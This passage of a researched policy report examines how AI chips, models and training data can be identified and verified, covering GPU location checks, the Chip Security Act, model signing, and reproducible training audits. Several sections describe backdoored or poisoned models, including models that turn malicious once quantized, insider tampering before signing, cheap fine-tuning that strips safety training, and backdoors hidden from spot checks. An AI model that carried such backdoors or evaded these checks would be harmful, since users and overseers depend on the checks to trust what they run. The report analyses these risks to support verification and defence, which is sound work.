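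The weak point of this arrangement is that the program runs on the suspect's own server, where the suspect can alter it. The result is much stronger if each GPU signs a fresh challenge with its built-in key and a landmark outside the owner's control measures the delay.

Nvidia's requirement also leaves out many chips, including those of US cloud companies operating abroad and of foreign buyers that are not neoclouds. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed a penalty for refusing. But the company does have some leverage, because cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

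Before the announcement, the industry was publicly sceptical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said otherwise in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia made location checks compulsory for some customers, so it evidently considers at least basic tracking feasible.

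### The Chip Security Act

The Act is not yet law. Huizenga introduced it in the House on May 15, 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on March 26, 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to the legislative record in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act.

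In early December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to keep the Act in the final defence package, according to people familiar with the talks cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the Act had changed minimally. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The Act became less demanding between its introduction and the amendment of June 2026:

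| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Chips must have a mechanism that verifies location before export | Exported chips need a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them |
| Deadline | 180 days after the Act becomes law | A final rule within one year |
| Acceptable methods | Any feasible technique for verifying location | Inspections, company declarations, timing checks with a landmark, or other methods that Commerce approves |
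| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to change how they function | Nothing directs Commerce to require a kill switch |
| Changes to hardware | Not excluded | Nothing directs Commerce to require them for location checks |

The June version covers chips for data centres outside the United States but not ordinary processors or network switches. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and harmed national security, and if its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

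A US company could declare that all its chips are accounted for, provided Commerce is satisfied that it keeps continuous and secure control of them. The text calls this an attestation, but it involves no signature from the hardware. Like cloud operators' endorsements of their own servers, it is unreliable if the company is dishonest. MIT Technology Review considers timing checks the hardest option to evade. According to Infobae, it also reported that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, found them the cheapest.

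### Security, privacy and cost

In August 2025, when some policymakers wanted kill switches in exported chips, Nvidia objected that they would give hackers a way into the chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This is a strong objection to a remote off switch, since anyone who stole the controls could shut down a hospital's servers or a whole data centre. It is weaker against a timing check, which only requires the chip to answer a message.

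Buyers may still worry that tracking will lead to tighter controls on their chips. IAPS says its method would only let owners make verifiable claims about where their chips are, but also suggests that regulators could later slow down or disable chips in forbidden places. Foster plans to propose in 2027 that each advanced processor be required to verify an operating licence before connecting. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible backdoors. A buyer in a third country might also prefer a Chinese chip to one that reports to a platform run by an American company.

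The location data is sensitive too. Under the June text, Commerce must prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops stricter requirements, and allow for countries whose laws keep data within their borders. A timing check can reveal less than a full inventory, since a result such as "within 500 km of Singapore" rules out China without identifying the building.

The direct cost of the software should be small for lawful buyers. Nvidia's tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require 10 more government employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It also puts the cost to companies that need no export licence below $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal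 law treats such costs as significant. But it doesn't count new licence conditions as a mandate, so the estimate leaves out most of what licensed exporters would spend on inspections and checks. Ten employees couldn't follow up many false alarms, so the companies would have to do most of that work.

### How much smuggling is there?

Whether such a registry is worth the effort depends partly on how many chips smugglers move, and the known cases give only a rough idea. Vietnam Star mentions Justice Department investigations into alleged rings that moved more than $160 million of Nvidia chips to China. The alleged server purchases in the New York case came to about $2.5 billion, though prosecutors don't say that all the servers reached China.

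If each GPU and its share of a server costs $40,000, those sums correspond to about 4,000 and 62,500 chips. These figures don't measure total smuggling, because they leave out whatever the authorities haven't discovered and include allegations that no court has tested. Nvidia has called the diversion found by authorities and the media "insignificant" compared with China's existing computing capacity, according to Infobae. The company has an interest in saying so, but a few thousand chips would matter little to a country that has far more. Tens of thousands would matter more if one developer held them, because it could use them together to train a large model.

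A registry would improve the estimate of how many exported chips are missing, even if it didn't help recover any. At present, nobody outside the trade can compare the number of chips sold to a country with the number running there. If regular checks found 90,000 of 100,000 exported chips and inspectors found another 7,000 in storage or awaiting repair, 3,000 would be unaccounted for.

### Renting instead of smuggling

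Some Chinese companies use chips they don't possess by renting computing power from data centres in other countries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The registry would show the expected chip, building and owner even while a Chinese developer trained a model on that chip from Shanghai.

The registry could record the renter as well as the owner. The Act's record would include each chip's "current end-user", but the June text doesn't define the term, and in a cloud the user of a chip can change within an hour. The renter may also be a shell company in Singapore with a Chinese parent. Cloud companies can find this out more easily from contracts, payments and identity documents than a chip maker can from a GPU's reply.

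Lawmakers and regulators are dealing with chip rentals separately. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clear authority over them, and the AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, has provisions against Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres. Commerce issued its own rule on rentals in November. Nvidia now wants its cloud customers to guarantee that restricted companies won't use their chips remotely, according to World Journal, but somebody has to check that declaration too.

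### Why none of these proposals uses a shared ledger

Under the Chip Security Act, the Secretary of Commerce would keep the record. IAPS proposes a centralised registry, and Nvidia manages the platform for its own tool. None of the three calls for a blockchain or a transparency log.

This is probably because a single government makes and enforces these rules. It already decides who gets a licence, so it has little need for other parties to agree on the entries. Exporters also want to keep their sales figures from competitors, and investigators don't want smugglers to know which chips they are looking for.

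A transparency log could still protect companies from mistakes or pressure inside the government. Commerce could log a hash of each exporter's report, with a random value added to the report before hashing so that outsiders couldn't guess its contents. If Commerce later accused an exporter of failing to report 500 missing servers, an exporter that had kept its inclusion proof could show that the report existed, even if somebody had deleted it from the department's database.

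The case for a shared ledger would be stronger if several governments kept the registry together. A chip might leave the United States for a server factory in Taiwan, go to a cloud company in Malaysia, and later reach a buyer in Japan. Each government would depend on the others' entries and might want proof that nobody had changed them. The same would apply to an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI computing.

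## What identifies a model, and when is a changed model still the same one?

A chip is a single physical object, but a model is a folder of files that anyone with access can copy, shrink or retrain, and the results may all go by the same name. The hospital's contract names a model and a version, but whoever controls the download site can replace the files and keep the name. Some publishers give their models a DOI, the kind of permanent identifier used for academic papers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, found that few had one. Those models were downloaded 29 times as often as the rest, though this may be because popular models are more likely to get a DOI.

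A hash is harder to separate from a model than a name or a number is. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard way to build a model's identity from hashes.

### Signing a model folder

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. Suppose the developer of the hospital's model has a folder of four files. The configuration file describes the model's architecture, the tokenizer splits text into pieces the model can process, and two weight files hold the billions of numbers that training produced. The manifest lists each file with its hash (these are invented, and cut to eight characters):

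| Path | Hash |
|---|---|
| config.json | 7c1e90ab |
| tokenizer.json | 02f4d6e3 |
| weights-1.safetensors | b85a1f77 |
| weights-2.safetensors | e39c4d10 |

By default, the signing tool uses Sigstore, a free signing service for software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. The tool hashes every file and writes the manifest.
2. The developer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that account and expires soon after the developer has signed the model.
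3. The tool signs the manifest with the matching secret key.
4. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in its public transparency log, Rekor, and returns an inclusion proof.
5. The tool saves the manifest, signature, certificate and proof in one small file, which the developer publishes next to the model.

When the supplier downloads the folder, it tells the tool whose signature to expect. The tool checks the signature, the certificate and the log proof, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. The certificate will have expired by then, but the log entry's timestamp shows that the developer signed while it was still valid.

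Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on one of IBM's Granite models. The check succeeds at first but fails after the configuration file is deleted, even though the weights are intact. The identity belongs to the whole folder, so a developer who corrects a typo in a signed text file has, strictly speaking, made a new model. The separate hashes at least show that the weights are unchanged.

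CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, suggests also combining the hashes into a single root hash, so that a test report or contract can refer to the model by one value. It recommends checking the files both after download and just before loading them. Each check takes little time. A computer that hashes 1 GB per second would need a little over two minutes for a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in Nvidia's catalogue.

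### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with access to a particular account or key signed these exact files, and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the signer trained the model. Nvidia marks its copy of Llama 3.1 as signed, but the signature is Nvidia's, so it can't reveal changes made before Nvidia signed. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, and advises developers to sign at both points.

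The signature also doesn't show that the model is safe, or that it is the one the supplier's server has loaded. A developer can attach further signed claims, such as a test score or a description of the training process, but these are only as reliable as the developer.

Users need to know whose signature to expect, because anyone can alter a model and validly sign it with their own account. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to check models against Nvidia's certificate, but has them download that certificate from the same Nvidia catalogue service that supplies the models. An attacker who took over the service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Customers can reduce this risk by storing the certificate in advance or confirming it through another channel.

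If an employee secretly signs a backdoored model as the company, the company can discover this by monitoring the transparency log for its own name, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises. But the log covers only models signed through Sigstore. Red Hat explains that a developer who signs with an ordinary certificate or a bare key supplies only that certificate or key, with no log entry.

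### Who signs models today

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing tool on April 4, 2025. Nvidia had begun signing all of its own models in its catalogue the month before. IBM signs its Granite models, though its *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing experimental. Red Hat's commercial signing product offers model signing as a technology preview, according to Red Hat's *Release Notes*. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has tried a prototype that automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) presents the prototype as an experiment for other sites to copy. Uploaders don't have to do anything extra, but the prototype can't detect changes made before the upload.

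IBM signed Granite models up to version 4.2 through Sigstore. From version 5.0 it uses a certificate that leads back to DigiCert, a commercial issuer. Nvidia also uses a certificate, so two of the best-known signers now rely on a method that needs no public log. Someone who stole IBM's signing key today could probably sign a false Granite model without leaving a public trace. Carlson, by contrast, wanted to replace the certificate issuer with a ledger.

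Sigstore is moving to a new version of its log, Rekor, but it announced in a 2026 post that the old version would remain the default for the foreseeable future. The new version and the move to post-quantum signatures both require changes to the software that developers use, so Sigstore would like to avoid disrupting its users twice.

Nobody seems to have counted how many public models have an OMS signature. The nearest measurement is older and counts the signatures developers can add to each change they make to a model. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) covers about 100,000 Hugging Face models with at least five recorded changes. In 2023, developers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes. Hugging Face could validate only 296 of those signatures, or one for every 6,800 changes. Even a valid signature applies only to that change,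 and the next change to the same model may be unsigned.

On Maven Central, which requires signatures on Java software, developers signed 97.1% of files in 2023, but more than a quarter of those signatures failed verification, mostly because of key problems. On Docker Hub, which has its own signing tool, Schorlemmer and colleagues found no invalid signatures, but developers signed only 1% of versions. Well-known cyberattacks had no measurable effect on signing anywhere. If Hugging Face both required and automated signatures, most public models would probably have a valid one before long. Until then, a registry that accepted only signed models would exclude most of the models people use.

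### Changes with and without a new hash

Suppose the developer has signed the hospital's model and the laboratory has tested it, but the supplier wants to run a smaller version to save money. The usual method is quantization, which stores each of the model's numbers with fewer bits. A model with seven billion numbers takes up 14 GB at 16 bits each and 3.5 GB at 4 bits, plus a little overhead. The quantized files have new hashes, although the model usually behaves much like the original.

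Fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, also changes the hashes, but it can change behaviour far more than quantization does. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and afterwards the model complied with nearly any harmful instruction. A changed hash doesn't show whether a model was fine-tuned in this way or harmlessly quantized.

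An adapter achieves much the same as fine-tuning with a small extra file. In the common method, called LoRA, the adapter contains two narrow tables of numbers, *B* and *A*, for each large table *W* that it modifies, and the software computes with

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The hashes of the original files don't change, so an inspector who checks only those would miss the adapter. Merging combines two or more models into one, for example by averaging their numbers, so the result has more than one parent.

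A system's behaviour can also change while the model stays the same, for example when the operator edits the system prompt, the instructions it puts before every conversation. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI traced the posts to an update that had brought back old instructions for the bot, and said the update was independent of the underlying language model. Checking the model's hash during the 16 hours the update was live would not have revealed the change.

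| Change | Hashes of the model's files | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to another file format | New | None, if the numbers are copied exactly |
| Quantization | New | Usually small, more at very low precision |
| Fine-tuning | New | Anything from negligible to the loss of safety training |
| Adapter | Same, with an extra file | As for fine-tuning |
| Merging | New | Hard to predict without testing |
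| New system prompt | Same | Can be very large |
| New filter on questions or answers | Same | Changes what users can obtain |
| New tool, such as email or web access | Same | Changes what the system can do, not only what it writes |

A registry's designers therefore have to decide whether it should identify the exact files, a model's place in a family tree of versions, or the whole configuration that an operator has put into service.

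### The exact files

A file hash is the easiest of these to check, and two parties can't disagree about whether two hashes match. But models that are the same for every practical purpose can have different hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, quantized one model into four formats on an Apple computer and a Linux computer with different types of processor. With the software's standard settings, three of the four formats had different bytes on the two machines.

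The cause was rounding. To compute *a* × *b* + *c*, the program on the Apple machine rounded once, at the end, while the program on the other machine rounded after the multiplication and again after the addition. Quantization stores numbers in blocks that share a scale, and a small rounding difference can change the scale chosen for a whole block. When Liu and Tsai turned off the combined multiply-and-add step, the results matched in all four formats. For one format, they also compared how well the two versions predicted text. The scores were 10.744 and 10.750 (lower is better), a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

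A more serious problem is that the developer's signature doesn't cover the quantized file. Volunteers and small groups do much of the quantizing, and Hugging Face (2026) reports that they now shape a meaningful part of what ordinary users can run. Such a group can sign its own file, but the signature proves only who made the file, and a group that had inserted a backdoor could sign too. To confirm that the file comes from the signed original, someone has to repeat the quantization and compare hashes.

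Liu and Tsai examined 198 of Hugging Face's most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. None recorded enough about how the publisher had built the quantization software for others to repeat the quantization without guessing. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, so most of the missing information was about software settings.

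They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. They reproduced one using only the published instructions. After they added the rounding setting and the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on one type of processor and five on the other. Some quantizers also use calibration data, which records how important each number is when the model reads sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed this data from the same sample text, the values typically differed by about 0.005%, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 blocks of data in the finished file. A publisher therefore has to supply its exact calibration data.

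A manifest could fix this by including the missing settings, which take up very little space. But a faithful copy can still be unsafe. Other researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized. Correct quantization of such a model produces a harmful file, and repeating it produces the same file. The laboratory would do better to test the quantized version that the hospital will use and put that version's hash in the report.

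### The family tree

A registry could instead record each model's parents. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular model, the registry's operators could look up every fine-tuned, quantized and merged version that might have inherited it. CoSAI recommends a new signature for every altered version. At the second of its three levels of maturity, these signatures link each model to the ones it came from. The third adds structured records of how developers made the model, and software can check these records against an organisation's rules.

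Most of these links are currently missing or unsigned. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found a base model listed for 29.6% of them. Some of the others have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, but a developer can also leave the field empty or fill it in falsely. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) calls the resulting misleading family histories "lineage mirages".

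The weights can supply some of the missing information. In April 2026 the network company Cisco released a free tool that compares two models and estimates whether they share an origin. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes its two stages. The tool first compares the models' architectures and classifies the models as related if the specifications are identical. If that is inconclusive, it looks for patterns in the weights that survive fine-tuning, such as the geometric relationships between the numbers that represent different words.

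The shortcut in the first stage seems risky because a developer can copy another model's published design and train a new model from scratch, and the tool would apparently count the two as relatives. The second stage gives better evidence but needs access to both sets of weights, which companies with closed models don't provide.

A model's ancestry is also a poor guide to its behaviour. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that complied with harmful requests was derived directly from the one that refused them. The hospital can use a record of ancestry to see that its model needs to be checked again, but it can't assume that the laboratory's results for a parent model also hold for a model derived from it.

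### The whole configuration

The hospital mostly cares about how the whole system behaves, so the registry could identify everything the operator has put together. If *m* is the root hash of the model's manifest, and *a*, *p*, *f* and *t* are the hashes of the adapter, the system prompt, the filters and the list of tools, the operator can join them and compute

*c* = H(*m*, *a*, *p*, *f*, *t*)

where H is the hash function. A change to any part gives a new value of *c*. The return of Grok's old instructions would have changed *p*, and therefore *c*.

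*c* also changes when someone corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt. A supplier that edits its prompt once a week creates 52 configurations a year, and no laboratory will test them all. The hospital would need a rule about which changes are acceptable, such as a new date in the prompt, and which require new tests. Some parts of the system are outside the supplier's control. If the system uses a web search service, the hash of the tool's description stays the same when the search company changes its results.

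Companies already have formats for this kind of inventory, which is called an AI bill of materials and lists models, datasets, software and settings. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes one tool that inventories a running service and marks each item as declared, inferred or unresolved. The distinction is useful to the hospital because a prompt that the supplier has only declared deserves less confidence than one that someone has checked. The paper also cautions against treating any such inventory as proof that a system is safe.

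Existing public records would fill only part of such an inventory. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated an inventory for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Every inventory had the required structure, but information about limitations, safety risks and intended use was often sparse or missing. These were models on a download site, so an inventory for a particular service would also need to list its prompts and filters.

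A registry can use more than one of these identities. The family tree and the configuration both depend on file hashes, because they have to refer to particular files. The tree is most useful for recalls, and the configuration is most useful for deciding whether a test result still applies. The hospital's contract should probably specify the configuration and list the changes that the supplier may make without asking.

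### Numbers issued by law

Governments have their own ways of identifying AI systems. The EU's AI Act requires providers to register in an EU database most systems for uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring or emergency triage, before putting them on the market. The hospital's summariser might not have to be registered. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

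The Act requires each entry to include the provider, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, the countries where it is available and whether it is still on the market. It doesn't require a file hash. An entry therefore identifies a product and its provider, and both can stay the same even if the model changes many times.

The Act has its own test for whether a changed system is still the same. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A new prompt could count as one, while quantizing the model might not. This test is closer than a hash to what the hospital cares about, but someone has to judge each case, and that is usually the provider at first.

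For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power instead. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on just ten examples, which took a tiny fraction of that computing power, removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

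Since August 2023, China has required companies to file generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion. Providers must pass a security assessment, and the Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of the services that have completed the process. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it. The lists give the model's name, the company, the region and the date, and apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use. A user can use the number to confirm that the named model went through the process. But the entry has no hash, so the user can't tell whether the app runs the version that officials assessed or a later one.

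The existing EU database could link these numbers to files. Besides the trade name, each entry must include any additional unambiguous reference that allows people to identify and trace the system. A provider could enter a root hash or the hash of the whole configuration there and update it with each release.

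## Can training data and the training process be identified in the same way?

Suppose the developer of the hospital's model says it trained the model on public web pages and licensed medical texts, and on none of the hospital's own patient letters. CoSAI notes that the methods for signing models can work for datasets too, so the developer can hash its data, sign the result and enter it in a registry. The entry identifies which data the developer means. Showing that the model was trained on those data is much harder, because a finished model contains no list of its training data, and training it again usually gives slightly different numbers.

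### A hash for a dataset

The developer could hash the whole dataset as one file, but a hash tree with one entry per document also allows proofs about single documents. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose training collection has 332 million documents. A tree of that size has 29 levels, so an inclusion proof takes 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

If a publisher asks whether one of its articles is in the data, the developer can answer with such a proof, which reveals almost nothing about the other documents. The proof does include the hash of the neighbouring entry, so if that entry is a short document, the publisher could guess its text and check the guess against the hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a different random value to each document before hashing and disclosing only the value added to the article.

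The hospital wants proof that its letters are absent, which takes more work. The developer has to give every document a code and sort the entries by code. If a letter's code begins with 5c, and two neighbouring entries have codes that begin with 5a and 5f, the letter is absent, because its entry would have to be between them. The codes can't include random values, because a document that isn't in the data was never given one. They can't be ordinary hashes if the data are secret, because outsiders could use them to test guesses about the documents. A verifiable random function, which Valsorda used to hide email addresses, would solve both problems. Somebody also has to confirm that the whole list is in order, or the developer could hide the letter among the entries that begin with 9.

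Even then, the proof covers only the exact text, because adding one comma to a document changes its code. The developer may also have trained on documents that it left out of the tree, and no proof about the tree can reveal that.

Datasets also change more than models do. The owner of a web page can edit it at any time, so its address doesn't identify its contents, and the developer has to hash a saved copy. Developers then filter and mix their sources. Donaghy and colleagues combined four public collections, kept only about a quarter of one of them, and dropped code files larger than 1 MB, so the hashes of the original collections don't identify what the model was trained on. The hash of the final mixture doesn't either, because training stopped after 89% of it, so an article can be in the tree without having been used in training.

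Deletion also causes problems, because European data protection law lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in some circumstances. If the developer removes a record and rebuilds the tree, the root changes, and the model's registry entry refers to a dataset that no longer exists. The developer could instead delete the record and its random value but keep the hash, so that the root and all other proofs stay valid. But nobody could then repeat the part of the training that used the record, and regulators would have to accept that the remaining hash is not personal data.

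### Two ledgers for data and models

Researchers have designed ledgers that link datasets to the models trained on them. *Distributed Ledger for Provenance Tracking of Artificial Intelligence Assets* (Lüthi, Gagnaux and Gygli, 2020) describes one meant to let companies share data and models without losing track of them. *Is Your AI Truly Yours?* (Sai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on copyright, and its system, IBIS, also records licences.

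| | Lüthi and colleagues | Sai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Ethereum, a public blockchain | Canton, a private blockchain |
| Dataset's identifier | Hash of its file | An assigned ID, with the web address of the source |
| Rest of the dataset's entry | Download address, description, parents, and the account that maintains it | Copyright owner, licence, models trained on it, and the model owner who added it |
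| Link from a model to its data | The dataset is a parent of the model | The model's entry lists dataset IDs |
| Link from a model to an earlier one | The earlier model is a parent | Each model's entry names the other |
| Who can read an entry | Anyone, though the data stay encrypted elsewhere | Only the parties to it |

In the 2020 design, algorithms also have entries. A dataset of anonymised records, for example, has both the raw records and the anonymising program as parents. The owner encrypts each file and stores it outside the blockchain. Someone who wants the file sends a request with a public key, and the owner replies on the blockchain with the file's decryption key, encrypted so that only the requester can read it. The owner therefore has a permanent list of everyone who received the key. If a patient demands erasure, the owner can ask everyone on the list to delete the data, but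 can't force them to.

Lüthi and colleagues tried the design on a project at the Technical University of Munich that trains models to follow the steps of a surgical operation. Each entry or request cost about $0.15, and the whole project cost less than $3. But Ethereum limits the size of a transaction, so an entry could have only about 1,200 parents. Registering 332 million documents one by one would have cost about $50 million and required some 277,000 intermediate datasets to connect them to a model. A single entry with the root of a hash tree of the documents would avoid this.

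In IBIS, a model's owner registers each dataset before training and looks for a licence that covers it. A smart contract then checks conditions such as the date and the country where the owner operates. If there is no valid licence, the owner negotiates one with the rights holder and both sign it on the ledger. A renewed licence becomes a new entry, so the old one remains available as evidence in a dispute. Before retraining a model, its owner can check the licences for everything that went into the earlier versions.

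The weak point is the link between an entry and the data it describes. IBIS's standard dataset entry has a web address but no hash, so the entry stays the same if the contents at that address change. Users can add fields to the entry. Only the model's owner writes the dataset and model entries, and the copyright owner can't read them. A publisher can see its licence but has to rely on a notification to learn which models used its articles. IBIS has a built-in licence for public-domain material that always passes the check, so a dishonest model owner could label a newspaper's archive as public domain.

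Neither paper reports any use beyond its own tests. Lüthi and colleagues ran their contract on a local network, without the waiting times of the real Ethereum. Sai and colleagues ran three ledger nodes on one rented server. Finding a model's datasets took about 1.5 seconds and finding its licences took about 3 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the number of datasets and earlier models. Some commercial platforms record training information on blockchains, but Allen and colleagues found that these platforms seem to keep much of the data and many of the intermediate models elsewhere, often where users can't reach them.

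### Parts lists for models

An AI bill of materials can also record a model's datasets, and it doesn't need a ledger. It is usually a file in CycloneDX or SPDX, formats that software companies already use to list the parts of their programs. A CycloneDX file for a model can include its name, version, licence, datasets and training settings, and links to the code and research papers it is based on.

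Erfan and colleagues scored the completeness of their 97,940 lists for Hugging Face models on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 54 and the highest score was 68.7. Only 39% of the lists named a dataset, and 25% gave any training settings. Nearly every list had a description of the model, but all except 211 of the descriptions were placeholder text. Among lists for models that linked to a research paper, 65% named a dataset, compared with 35% of the rest.

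Some of the gaps probably come from the software that generated the lists. The field for intended use was empty in every list, even though at least one of those developers had very likely written something about it.

Even a complete list may not identify the data. "Wikipedia" could refer to any of hundreds of versions in many languages, so the list would also need a hash of the data. Like a ledger entry, the list would still only be a claim by the developer.

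### Why a second training run gives a different model

Training a model again with the same data and code will almost never produce the same hash, so comparing hashes is not a reliable way to check a developer's account of the training. Allen and colleagues conclude that randomness in most training makes it infeasible, "even in principle", to verify that a given process produced a model's weights.

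Part of the variation is deliberate, because training starts from random numbers and usually takes the data in random order. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs with different random starts produce different but equally valid models. A developer can remove this variation by publishing the seed, the number from which the software generates the random numbers. But the checker also needs the same generator. Donaghy and colleagues note that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU turn the same seed into three different sequences.

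The rest comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and a training cluster splits them again among its GPUs, so the order depends on the type and number of chips.

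In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters on two GPUs and then on four, changing nothing else. The results differed, although repeating the run on two GPUs gave exactly the same bits. With the 4-bit numbers that make training cheaper, the change in GPUs altered 18 times as many of the model's predicted words as it did with 16-bit numbers, even before training began. Such differences can grow, and according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in effects this small end up as meaningfully different models.

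### Repeating the training on the same machines

A checker with the same kind of machines, arranged in the same way, can often reproduce the same bits. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes fixing the seed, which takes little compute, from making every operation give identical bits, which slows training. The slowdown can be small; a comparison by Rhyner and colleagues puts it at 2% for Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software.

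Large developers already have a reason to accept this, because a repeatable run makes errors easier to find. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compare training runs bit by bit to find faults in the production systems of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the training software of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end. These developers could probably repeat their own runs for a visiting inspector, but few outsiders have thousands of the same GPUs to repeat the runs themselves.

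### Repeating a small part on other machines

Outsiders can repeat a small part of the training run if the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state taken at regular intervals. According to *SciCheck*, repeating a few training steps from a known checkpoint with a known sequence of data gives the same result, apart from rounding differences. The checker loads one checkpoint, trains until the next, and accepts the result if it is close enough to the developer's.

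The tolerance leaves some room for cheating. Allen and colleagues warn about this for a different method, in which a dishonest participant could look for weights that are close to the correct ones but make the model behave maliciously. The permitted errors can also add up, because every check starts from the developer's own checkpoint. If a run has 800 stretches between checkpoints, and each may be off by a small amount *e*, the final model could be off by up to 800*e*.

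Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the need for a tolerance. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every type of chip and rounds them in the same way. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so every chip generates the same number. The order of the documents depends only on the seed and the list of files, however many GPUs share the work.

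They used this software to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs for about four weeks. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 of the 80,957 training steps, and hashes for individual steps. An auditor can load a checkpoint on a home computer, repeat the work of all 48 GPUs one after another, and compare the resulting hash with the published one, which will differ if even a single bit is wrong.

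At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on a single server, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to audit a typical step, 25 hours for the stretch between two checkpoints, and 2.4 years for the whole run. They therefore want many volunteers to share the work.

Spot checks aren't enough, because a developer can plant a backdoor with just a few documents. The run has about 810 stretches. If one of them is false and auditors check 81 at random, they have a 10% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, they would have to check 770. Donaghy and colleagues similarly object that earlier methods, such as proof-of-learning (2021) and proof-of-training-data, give only probabilistic evidence.

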